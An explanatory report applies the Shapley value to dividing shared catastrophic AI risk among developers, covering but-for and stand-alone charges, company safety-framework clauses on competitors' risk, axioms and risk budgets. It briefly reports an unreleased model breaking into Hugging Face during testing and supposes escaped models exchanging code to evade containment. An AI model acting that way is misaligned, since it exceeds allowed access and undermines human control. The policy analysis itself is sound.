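# Dividing a Shared Catastrophic Risk among AI Developers with the Shapley Value

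## Joint risk and the rival ways of charging for it

Several companies are building AI systems so capable that an accident or a malicious user could cause harm on a very large scale. The companies create this risk together, but a regulator taxing it, an insurer pricing it or a court apportioning it needs to know each company's share. Cooperative game theory, the branch of economics that studies how to divide the benefits or costs of a common activity, offers the Shapley value for this purpose. It charges each party the average amount that party adds to the total, taken over every order in which the parties could arrive. Two simpler rules exist, but both fail with as few as two developers.

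Suppose that developer A would create a 10% risk of catastrophe if it were the only AI developer in the world, and that the same is true of developer B. Suppose also that the risk is still 10% when both are active. Misuse could produce this pattern. For example, a terrorist group might want a model's help in making a biological weapon. If each company's model is good enough on its own, access to both would not improve the group's chances.

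One way to charge A is by how much lower the risk would be without it, given that B is there. The risk is 10% either way, so this charge is zero. It is called the but-for charge, after the legal test of whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. B's but-for charge is also zero, so neither developer is charged for any of the 10% risk. The other way is to charge A for the risk it would create by itself. This stand-alone charge is 10% for A and 10% for B, which adds up to 20%, twice the joint risk.

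Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has long faced this puzzle. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) starts from the standard case of two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have been enough. In its version, taken from the American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, Rosaria and Vincenzo are camping separately in a dry forest. Each neglects to put out a campfire, and the fires spread, merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Under the but-for test, neither camper's negligence is a cause, because the other's fire would have destroyed the lodge anyway. The Restatement instead treats each camper's negligence as a cause. Ferey and Dehez make the general point that a person can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it.

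Naming both campers as causes establishes that each owes something but not how much. A court cannot simply fall back on the stand-alone charge either, as another of the Restatement's illustrations shows. Able, Baker and Charlie each lean carelessly on a car parked at a lookout, and it goes over the edge. One man's push would not have moved the car, but any two men's would have. Neither the stand-alone charge nor the but-for charge makes anyone pay for the loss, since no man could have moved the car alone and the other two would have pushed it over without him.

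A court in these cases considers a loss that has already happened. AI developers might cause a loss in the future, so we have to divide its probability instead.

### Terms and symbols

A developer is an organisation that trains and runs advanced AI systems, and the theory treats each one as a single player. N is the set of all developers. A coalition, S, is any group of developers who are assumed to be active while the others are absent. Its members need not cooperate or even know of one another. The coalition risk, v(S), is the probability of catastrophe if only the developers in S are active. It can also stand for the expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the size of the harm. With no developers there is no AI catastrophe, so v(∅) = 0. The total risk, v(N), is the coalition risk when every developer is active, as in the actual world. All smaller coalitions are hypothetical.

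When developer i joins a group S, the risk changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to that group. Both simple charges are marginal contributions. The stand-alone charge, v({i}), is what i adds when no other developer is present, and the but-for charge, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), is what i adds when all the others already are.

How far the two charges miss depends on how the risks combine. In each of these invented cases the total risk is 10%:

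| How the risks combine | A alone | B alone | Both | But-for charges, summed | Stand-alone charges, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| They add | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| They compound | 2% | 2% | 10% | 16% | 4% |

One would expect risks to compound in a race, where each developer cuts corners because the other is close behind. Game theorists call a risk submodular if it overlaps, meaning that a developer adds less risk when more others are already active, and supermodular if it compounds, meaning that a developer adds more. But-for charges sum to less than the total risk when risks overlap and more than the total when they compound. Stand-alone charges sum to too much when risks overlap and too little when they compound. Both methods give the correct total only when the risks simply add.

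These numbers have no meaning until the catastrophic event is defined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms that advanced AI might do, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and this report uses the term in the same sense. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets a far lower threshold for severe harm of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer's share could differ a great deal between the two definitions, since a company with many careless users may contribute much of the risk of fifty-death incidents but very little of the risk that civilisation ends. Severity also bears on the choice between probability and expected loss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues,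 2026) follows the safety standard that defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm to people. Probability alone is enough only if all the catastrophes in question are about equally bad.

Every v(S) in a calculation also has to cover the same years. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to about 9.6% over ten years, so "a 10% risk" could mean roughly 1% a year for a decade or 10% in a single year.

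Under a risk budget, someone, most likely a regulator, sets a ceiling on total catastrophic risk, say 1% over ten years, and divides it into a ceiling for each developer.

### Company rules on competitors' risk

AI companies already use something close to the but-for charge when they decide how strong their own safeguards must be. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, reviews the industry's safety frameworks, the documents in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it watches for and how it will respond if it finds them. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models add beyond the risk from competitors' existing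 models.

Meta's wording came closest to a pure but-for test. A model reached its critical threshold only if a given threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. On a literal reading, neither of two equally capable models would ever reach it, just as neither camper counts as a cause of the lodge fire under a but-for test. Williams and colleagues found it unclear, however, how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft and Amazon considered what a model offers beyond tools already available, which may include other companies' models. Google DeepMind allowed itself to adjust security levels for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.

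Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons in any detail. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 said that if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as of April 2025, generally barred the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently minimised the associated risks. OpenAI justified the exception, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, on the grounds that a rival's unguarded model limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. Before using the exception, OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that a rival had released such a model and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk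 of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

This makes some sense. Safeguards take time and money, and they may add very little safety if a would-be attacker can get the same help from another developer. The companies compare the risk under their own strong safeguards with the risk under weak ones, while the but-for charge compares the risk with and without a developer. But both hold everyone else fixed and count only the last increment.

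The brief's practical objection is that a company can hardly establish the three things it would need to know: that the rival's model has passed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would leave total risk roughly unchanged. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards while unsure whether the model had passed the threshold. Judging a rival's model from outside is harder, and a company under competitive pressure has a motive to err in its own favour.

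Even with perfect information, the argument for relaxing works only where risks overlap, and Williams and colleagues give reasons to think that many do not:

- Accidents grow with the number of users exposed. If a model gives dangerous health advice or assists a suicide attempt, a second careless company brings its own customers into danger on top of the first company's.
- Misuse overlaps fully only if bad actors know about the rival's lax model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. The brief rates the knowledge and the easy switching as questionable, and the lack of any gain from combining models as unlikely. The terrorist group in the opening example is thus an idealisation.
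- Loss of control may add or compound. If one risky model carries a 1% chance of it, two could double the figure, and models that had escaped might exchange code and strategies and become harder still to contain.

Williams and colleagues also worry that safeguards could erode gradually. If ten companies in turn each accept an extra half a percentage point of risk as too small to matter, total risk rises by five percentage points even though every company has passed its own test. Safeguards could also erode quickly if one company defects and the rest adopt its lower standard so as not to fall behind. Williams and colleagues base their argument on the structure of the provisions and do not report a case of a company lowering its safeguards under one.

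They also warn about legal liability, using the example of a worker who develops cancer after a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that precautions at that mine alone would have changed nothing. Some courts would hold all five owners liable anyway. The example has the same structure as the car at the lookout, but with five parties instead of three.

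### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic has since rebuilt its policy around shared risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that approach on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic now writes that catastrophic risk depends on multiple developers, and that a careful company that paused alone might leave the world less safe by letting the least careful set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It describes its earlier policy as a promise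 to keep absolute risk acceptable regardless of competitors, but that description is too simple, given the escape clause of May 2025.

Anthropic now has a procedure for the appeal to competitors' risk, now called "marginal risk analysis". If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly on the ground that its own systems add relatively little, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what part the comparison played, what benefits it expects and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers at the company, must approve the risk report. Anthropic has also promised to disclose when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. It has in effect promised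 to disclose both its marginal risk, which is akin to the but-for charge, and its absolute risk, which is nearer to the stand-alone charge.

Competitors can now also push Anthropic's standards up. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a model able to automate AI research, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety. The blogger thezvi still objected, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions.

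OpenAI's position is less settled. When it published its legal-compliance framework on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing, and that its forthcoming model Astra appeared to be near the critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the old framework and found that Astra did meet the threshold. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. The future of the competitor clause depends on that revision.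 On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. Such standards would weaken the case for the clause, which assumes that a rival has lower ones.

Both companies' documents describe measuring a model against the technology of a past year, which comes close to a stand-alone charge. In its framework for legal compliance, OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice weapon-maker against the tools available in 2021. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines exclude every rival's recent models, so a competitor's release in 2026 cannot reduce the measured figure. Anthropic considers rivals later, when it decides whether to go ahead.

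### What a dividing rule has to do

These provisions help a company decide what to do next. They do not divide the total risk among developers, and if every developer reported its marginal risk, the sum could be almost any amount. A dividing rule takes the coalition risks v(S) as given and returns one charge for each developer. The charges should sum exactly to v(N), whether the risks overlap, add or compound. They should also reflect each developer's contribution, even when the presence of others hides it.

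An equal split of 5% each seems right for two identical developers, but the division is less obvious when they differ. Suppose A alone would bring a risk of 10%, B alone 4%, and both together 10%. The but-for charges are 6% for A and 0% for B, which leaves 4% unassigned, while the stand-alone charges add up to 14%. Charging the developers in order of arrival gives the right total. If A came first, A is charged 10% and B nothing; if B came first, B is charged 4% and A 6%. But B's charge then depends entirely on who came first, so a rule meant to divide the risk by what each developer contributes needs some way to remove the effect of arrival order.

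## The Shapley value as an average over all orders

The Shapley value removes the effect of arrival order by averaging each developer's charge over every possible order. In the example above, A is charged 10% or 6% depending on the order, so its Shapley charge is 8%. B is charged 4% or nothing, so its Shapley charge is 2%. The Shapley charges sum to the total risk because the charges in each order do.

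Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, developed the rule in the early 1950s as a doctoral student at Princeton. He wanted to know what a player could expect to gain from a game before play began. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the answer as a player's expected marginal worth to "a coalition formed at random". One of his examples involves landless peasants and a landlord who owns a cornfield but does not work it. If the landlord arrives first, he adds nothing, because nobody is there to farm. If he arrives after two peasants, he adds the whole crop that two peasants can grow, because they could grow nothing without his field. His share is the average of what he adds over every possible place in the order of arrival, and the peasants split the rest equally.

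The procedure is the same for a harm. When the three men lean on the car at the lookout, the second man to lean sends it over the edge, whatever the order. Each man comes second in a third of the orders, so each owes a third of the loss, although his but-for and stand-alone charges were both zero.

### The formula

With n developers there are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which comes to 6 for three developers and more than 3.6 million for ten. But many of them give the same result. What developer i adds on arrival depends on which developers are already there and not on the order in which they came. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the standard formula for i's charge, φᵢ:

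φᵢ = Σ [ s!(n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group, and s is the number of developers in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is its weight, the fraction of all orders in which the developers ahead of i are exactly the members of S. Those s developers can arrive in s! orders and the n − s − 1 developers behind i in (n − s − 1)! orders, so the fraction is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. Some texts, including *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007), let S include i and write the weight as (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!, which gives the same charges.

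With three developers, the weights are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one, and 1/3 for the group of both others. The weights for all groups of a given size add up to 1/n, because i is equally likely to have any place in the line. The stand-alone charge and the but-for charge are the terms for the smallest and largest groups, so each has a weight of 1/n. With two developers, these are the only terms, so the Shapley charge is their average.

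### An example with three developers

Suppose that A and B would each create a 10% risk of catastrophe and C a 2% risk, and that the three risks are independent. The chance that neither A nor B causes a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the risk with both active is 19%. The same method gives 11.8% for A and C, 11.8% for B and C, and 20.62% for all three. Each row of the table shows what the developers add in one order of arrival, in percentage points:

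| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10.00 | 9.00 | 1.62 |
| A, C, B | 10.00 | 8.82 | 1.80 |
| B, A, C | 9.00 | 10.00 | 1.62 |
| B, C, A | 8.82 | 10.00 | 1.80 |
| C, A, B | 9.80 | 8.82 | 2.00 |
| C, B, A | 8.82 | 9.80 | 2.00 |
| Average (Shapley charge) | 9.41 | 9.41 | 1.81 |

Every row sums to 20.62, and so do the averages before rounding. The formula gives the same answer with four terms instead of six. For A, the sum is (1/3 × 10) + (1/6 × 9) + (1/6 × 9.8) + (1/3 × 8.82) = 9.41.

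The two simple charges are not far off:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for charge | 8.82 | 8.82 | 1.62 | 19.26 |
| Shapley charge | 9.41 | 9.41 | 1.81 | 20.62 |
| Stand-alone charge | 10.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 22.00 |

The rules differ only because two or more developers might each cause a catastrophe, which is very unlikely when the risks are small and independent. If every risk were a tenth as large, A's but-for charge would be 0.988%, its Shapley charge 0.994% and its stand-alone charge 1%. No one could estimate catastrophic risk precisely enough for such differences to matter, so a regulator who believed the risks were small and independent could use whichever charge was easiest to calculate. The choice of rule matters when the risk from one developer depends heavily on whether others are present, as it does with interchangeable models or in a race.

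### The four axioms

AI developers do not enter the industry in a random order, and the case for the Shapley value does not assume that they do. Random arrival is a convenient way to remember the formula, as Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, point out, but it is not the reason for using it. The reason is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, which game theorists call axioms:

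- Efficiency: the charges sum exactly to the total risk, v(N).
- Symmetry: two developers who add the same risk to every group of the others pay the same.
- Null player: a developer that adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- Additivity: charges for two separate losses, added up, equal the charge for both losses together.

The first axiom, efficiency, requires only that the charges add up exactly to the total, which is what a regulator needs when dividing a risk budget. As Serrano notes, the name is unfortunate, since the axiom does not mean that the outcome has the least social cost. Shapley had three axioms because he combined efficiency with the null-player condition. His symmetry axiom was also a little stronger, requiring that if the players swap names, their payoffs swap too and nothing else changes. Bienvenu and colleagues show that the weaker version above is enough.

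If we give up any one of the four, other rules become possible. Here is one for each axiom, with its charges in the three-developer example:

| Axiom given up | A rule that satisfies the other three | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Stand-alone charge | 10.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| Symmetry | Charge in the fixed order A, B, C | 10.00 | 9.00 | 1.62 |
| Null player | Equal split | 6.87 | 6.87 | 6.87 |
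| Additivity | Split the total in proportion to stand-alone charges | 9.37 | 9.37 | 1.87 |

(The last rule needs a supplement for cases like the car at the lookout, where every stand-alone charge is zero. An equal split among all who are not null players would do.)

The fixed-order rule is one of a large family of rules. In *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018) keep efficiency and additivity but replace the other two axioms with reasonableness, which requires that nobody receive less than their smallest marginal contribution or more than their largest. They prove that every rule meeting these conditions is a weighted average over orders of arrival. A regulator could therefore give extra weight to the order in which developers actually reached some dangerous capability, and the charges would still add up to the total risk. Symmetry rules this out because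 it requires equal charges for developers who differ only in when they reached the capability.

### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The proof breaks a complicated risk into simple pieces whose charges are obvious, then adds the pieces back together. *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) goes through the proof for three players.

Start with the simple pieces. Choose a group of developers, T, and imagine a loss of size c that happens if every member of T is active and does not happen otherwise. The members might, for example, have models that are dangerous only in combination. Game theorists call this a unanimity game. Three of the axioms are enough to settle who pays:

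1. Developers outside T add nothing to any group, so by the null-player axiom they pay nothing.
2. Any two members of T are interchangeable, since neither can complete the group while the other is missing. By symmetry, all members pay the same.
3. By efficiency, the payments sum to c. If T has t members, each of them pays c/t.

Next, every possible pattern of coalition risks is a sum of such pieces, one for each non-empty group. To find them, work upwards from the smallest groups. The piece for a single developer is its stand-alone risk. The piece for a pair is whatever we must add to the two single pieces to reach the pair's actual risk, and the piece for a trio is whatever is still missing once we have counted its singles and pairs. In symbols, the piece for T is

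c(T) = Σ (−1)^(t − s) × v(S), summed over every group S within T.

This number is called the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. A group's dividend is negative if its members' risks overlap and adding up the dividends of its smaller subgroups counts that overlap too many times.

The last step uses additivity, which requires that if the risk is a sum of pieces, each developer's charge is the sum of its charges for the pieces. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) describes the resulting rule, the Shapley value, as sharing each group's dividend equally among its members. The axioms determine the charges at every step, so at most one rule can satisfy them.

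The average over all orders satisfies the four axioms. In every order, the increases sum to v(N) and a null player's increase is zero, so the same is true of the averages. Two interchangeable developers have the same average because every order has a counterpart in which they trade places, with everyone else in the same position. When two losses are added together, a developer's increase to the total is the sum of its increases to each, so its averages add in the same way.

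In the three-developer example there are seven pieces:

| Group | Piece | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1000 | 0.10000 | – | – |
| B | 0.1000 | – | 0.10000 | – |
| C | 0.0200 | – | – | 0.02000 |
| A and B | −0.0100 | −0.00500 | −0.00500 | – |
| A and C | −0.0020 | −0.00100 | – | −0.00100 |
| B and C | −0.0020 | – | −0.00100 | −0.00100 |
| All three | +0.0002 | +0.00007 | +0.00007 | +0.00007 |
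| Sum | 0.2062 | 0.09407 | 0.09407 | 0.01807 |

The bottom row matches the averages over the six orders. There is a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that A and B would each cause a catastrophe, and their stand-alone risks count it twice. The piece of −0.01 removes the double counting, and A and B share this correction equally. The last piece, +0.0002, adds back the case in which all three would cause a catastrophe, because the three corrections for pairs subtract it one time too many.

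### The hypothetical cases in the proof

It is hard to judge what would be a fair division of a negative piece, because the situation it describes is impossible. A piece of −0.01, taken by itself, means that two developers together push the risk below zero. We can avoid negative pieces by moving them to the other side of the equation. The actual risk plus pieces of 0.01, 0.002 and 0.002 for the three pairs then equals the sum of the four positive pieces. Every loss in this equation is positive, and applying additivity to both sides gives the same charges as before.

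Hypothetical developers that add no risk are harder to avoid. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that Shapley's axioms still single out his value if we apply them only to monotone games, in which an extra player never lowers the total. They no longer do so if we apply them only to games in which an extra player always raises the total, as in the three-developer example. If we considered only these games, there would be no null players, so the null-player axiom would never apply, and an equal split of 6.87% each would satisfy all four axioms. To defend C's lower charge with the axioms, we therefore need a view about what C should be charged in some other situation where it adds no risk.

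That situation doesn't have to be far-fetched. In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) proved that the axioms need only apply to games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the original game. Here, a subgame is the same set of risks with some of the developers shut down. If C shuts down, it becomes a null player, and A and B divide the remaining 19% between them. Most people would agree that C's share should then be zero.

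### Young's alternative

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as fair. Serrano thinks it has the least normative content and describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. In some applications it hardly makes sense. For example, Bienvenu and colleagues study how responsible each fact in a database is for the answer to a yes-or-no question, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Two such answers can sum to 2, which is not the answer to any yes-or-no question. Probabilities have a similar problem, because the chances of two catastrophes can sum to more than 100%. Expected losses don't have this problem, because they have no upper limit.

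Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, characterized the Shapley value without assuming additivity. He kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with strong monotonicity, which requires that a developer's charge not fall if the risk it adds to each group stays the same or rises. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these three conditions. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) explains that strong monotonicity can be replaced with a weaker condition called marginality, which requires that a developer's charge stay the same if all its marginal contributions stay the same.

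Splitting the total in proportion to stand-alone charges fails this test. Suppose A and B would each create a 2% risk alone and a 10% risk together. A adds 2 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, and the proportional rule charges it 5 points. Now suppose B's stand-alone risk rises to 8% and the total to 16%. A still adds the same amounts in each position, but its charge falls to 3.2 points because B's share of the stand-alone risk has grown. The Shapley value charges A 5 points in both cases.

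The proof of Young's theorem uses the same pieces as Shapley's. If no group creates any risk, symmetry and efficiency make every player's charge zero. A null player adds nothing to any group, both in this riskless case and when other players create risk, so by marginality its charge is also zero in the risky case. The null-player axiom therefore follows from symmetry, efficiency and marginality.

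To find A's charge in the three-developer example, we delete the pieces for B, for C, and for B and C together. None of them affects what A adds to any group, so by marginality A's charge does not change. The four remaining pieces sum to 8.82%. Deleting pieces from this reduced game in the same way gives charges of −0.49% for B and −0.09% for C, which are negative because B and C only lower the risk in the reduced game. By efficiency, A's charge is the remainder, 9.41%. Each round of deletion leaves fewer pieces, until the only charges still to be found are those of developers who belong to every remaining piece. By symmetry, these developers split the remainder equally.

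Some people find Young's conditions easier to accept because strong monotonicity sounds like an ordinary demand for fairness. A developer that became safer in every circumstance would have good reason to complain if its charge went up. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, chose efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity as their axioms for dividing a group's blame among its members. Young also thought his result supported using the value where the underlying game keeps changing, as in cost allocation. Catastrophic risk from AI is such a case, since the coalition risks could change with every new model.

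Young's theorem does not help anyone who thinks additivity is wrong, because any rule that meets his three conditions is also additive. Marginality is also stronger than it may look, because once we know how much risk a developer adds to each group, nothing else about the developer can affect its charge, including how careful it was, how much good its products do and how much it can afford to pay. Shapley's axioms have the same consequence. If the risk a developer adds to each group is the same in two situations, the developer is a null player in the difference between them, so additivity and the null-player axiom together require its charge to be the same in both.

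## Efficiency, additivity and the shared risk budget

Efficiency is the axiom that matters most to a regulator with a risk budget. Suppose the regulator wants total risk to be no more than B and gives each developer i a ceiling bᵢ, with the ceilings adding up to B. If every developer's Shapley charge is within its ceiling, then

v(N) = Σ φᵢ ≤ Σ bᵢ = B.

By the efficiency axiom, the developers' Shapley values sum to the total risk. If no developer exceeds its ceiling, this sum is at most the sum of the ceilings, which the regulator has set to fit within the budget. Total risk is then within the budget, whether the risks overlap, add or compound. If total risk exceeds the budget, at least one developer must be over its ceiling, and the regulator knows whom to approach first. A developer can also exceed its ceiling while total risk stays within the budget. For example, with a budget of 1% and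 two ceilings of 0.5%, Shapley values of 0.6% and 0.2% put one developer over its ceiling, but the total is only 0.8%.

With but-for charges, total risk can exceed the budget even when every developer stays within its ceiling. In the opening example, the two interchangeable developers each have a but-for charge of zero, so both would meet a ceiling of 0.5% even though the total risk is 10%, ten times the 1% budget.

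Any rule that satisfies efficiency, including an equal split, gives the guarantee. Rules that average marginal contributions with weights other than Shapley's generally do not. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such rules, which relax efficiency and symmetry. One of them, the Banzhaf value, gives equal weight to every group of the other developers. If each of three interchangeable developers adds 10% risk to the empty group and nothing to the other three groups, each has a Banzhaf charge of 2.5%. The charges sum to 7.5%, so a budget of 7.5% would appear to be met even though the risk is 10%.

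Economists have already worked out a budget of this kind for banks. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, set a target for the risk of the whole banking system and ask how much capital each bank must hold to meet it. In one stylised example, two groups of banks differ only in their exposure to a common shock. If every bank holds the same proportion of capital, the system needs capital worth 4% of its assets. Requirements that equalise the banks' Shapley charges meet the same target with 3.8%, and the minimum is 3.78%. The guarantee holds for any set of ceilings that sum to the budget, so the choice among them can be based on cost or fairness.

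The size of an AI budget is a separate decision. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, surveys other industries and suggests that the maximum tolerable frequency of events killing at least 1,000 people lies between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion a year. Some safety limits cap the risk from each source instead of the total. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. Doubling the number of plants could then double the total risk without any plant breaking the limit. An AI regulator who wants to cap the total has to recalculate each developer's ceiling whenever a new developer enters.

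### When the simple charges fall short

With two developers, the simple charges missed the total in opposite directions when risks overlapped or compounded. The same is true for any number of developers. In symbols, risk is submodular if, for any group S contained in a larger group T, and any developer i outside both,

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

Every group that i could join contains the empty group and lies within the group of all the others. The most i can add is therefore its stand-alone charge and the least is its but-for charge. The Shapley charge is an average of what i adds, so it lies between them:

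v({i}) ≥ φᵢ ≥ v(N) − v(N∖{i}).

Adding this up over all developers, and using efficiency for the middle term, gives

Σ v({i}) ≥ v(N) ≥ Σ [v(N) − v(N∖{i})].

For supermodular risk, every inequality reverses, and duality explains why. The dual of a pattern of risks v is v*(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S), the risk that would disappear if group S shut down. As Pintér notes, the dual of a supermodular pattern is submodular. Each developer's stand-alone charge under the dual equals its but-for charge under the original.

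A regulator could therefore apply the ceilings to stand-alone charges if it were sure that risks overlap, or to but-for charges if it were sure that they compound. Either method would protect the budget, but would be stricter than necessary. However, risks can compound at first and then overlap, as with the car at the lookout, where both simple charges were zero for everyone. The same would happen if attackers needed to combine any two of three companies' models, and neither simple charge would then protect the budget.

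### A race between two developers

Suppose developer A alone would create a 6% risk and developer B alone a 4% risk, but competition leads both to cut corners, raising the total risk to 20%. If A arrives first, it adds 6 percentage points and B adds 14. If B arrives first, it adds 4 and A adds 16.

| Rule | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone charge | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Shapley charge | 11% | 9% | 20% |
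| But-for charge | 16% | 14% | 30% |

Ten points of risk exist only because both developers are active. The stand-alone charges omit these points, which would weaken the developers' incentive to prevent them. The but-for charges count them twice, while the Shapley charges count them once and assign five to each developer.

With a budget of 10% and ceilings of 6% and 4%, both developers would pass a stand-alone test while together creating twice the permitted risk. With a budget of 20% and ceilings of 11% and 9%, both would fail a but-for test even though their combined risk exactly equaled the budget.

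Shapley returned to compounding games, which game theorists call convex or supermodular, in *Cores of convex games* (1971). The core of a game is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by acting alone. When players divide a gain, every group must receive at least what it could produce by itself. When they divide a risk, the same condition requires that every group be assigned at least the risk it would create by itself. In the race, A must be assigned at least 6% and B at least 4%, so the core runs from 6% for A and 14% for B to 16% for A and 4% for B. These two extremes are the divisions given by the two orders of arrival, and the Shapley value is their midpoint. In larger convex games, the Shapley value is the centre of gravity of the core's corners.

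### Paying for a rival's entry

The main objection to Shapley ceilings is that a rival's conduct can push a developer over its ceiling. A's charge is 6% when it is alone and 11% after B enters, so B's entry would put A in breach of an 8% ceiling.

The same thing can happen to banks, even when total risk falls. In one of the systems that Tarashev and colleagues model, three big banks hold 40% of the assets and small banks hold the rest. Splitting the small banks' assets among 25 banks instead of 5 raises the big banks' share of the system's risk from 43% to 68%, though the big banks themselves don't change. Total risk falls slightly, from 9.8 to 9.2 cents per dollar, but the big banks' combined charge rises from about 4.2 to 6.3 cents.

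In *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) look for rules that insurers and governments can use to pool their losses without leaving any existing member worse off when another joins. The Shapley rule does not generally have this property. A newcomer to a pool creates a saving that the members can share, whereas a newcomer to a race creates extra risk. When the total is 20%, no rule that satisfies efficiency can hold A at 6% and B at 4%. Such a rule can keep A at 6% only by assigning B the other 14%.

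How entry affects the Shapley charges depends on the pattern of risk. *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (2007) discusses schemes in which a player's share never falls as the group grows, and the Shapley value provides one for every convex game. This benefits players who are sharing a gain, but when risks compound, the shares are charges, and a new entrant never lowers anybody's charge. When risks overlap, the inequality reverses, so a new entrant never raises anybody's charge. The objection therefore applies only where some risks compound.

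Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that the extra ten points are joint. B's presence raises A's charge by five points, from 6% to 11%, and A's presence raises B's by five points, from 4% to 9%. Game theorists call this property balanced contributions. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, describe it as a statement about fairness and say that additivity is not one. Roger Myerson showed in 1980 that the Shapley value is the only efficient rule with balanced contributions. The proof for two developers is that balanced contributions requires φ_A − 6 = φ_B − 4, efficiency requires φ_A + φ_B = 20, and only φ_A = 11 and φ_B = 9 satisfy both. For three developers, we start from the charges for each pair and solve again, and we repeat this step for each larger group.

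This reply is convincing if each developer weakens its safeguards because of the other. But suppose A's safeguards never change, and its models carry a 6% risk whether or not B exists. B, in a hurry to catch up, releases models that carry a 14% risk, and for simplicity the two risks add. The coalition risks are still 6% for A alone, 4% for B alone and 20% for both, so A's share is still 11%, although five of those percentage points come from accidents at B. B would not have hurried without A to chase, but that seems a weak reason to find A in breach of a safety ceiling.

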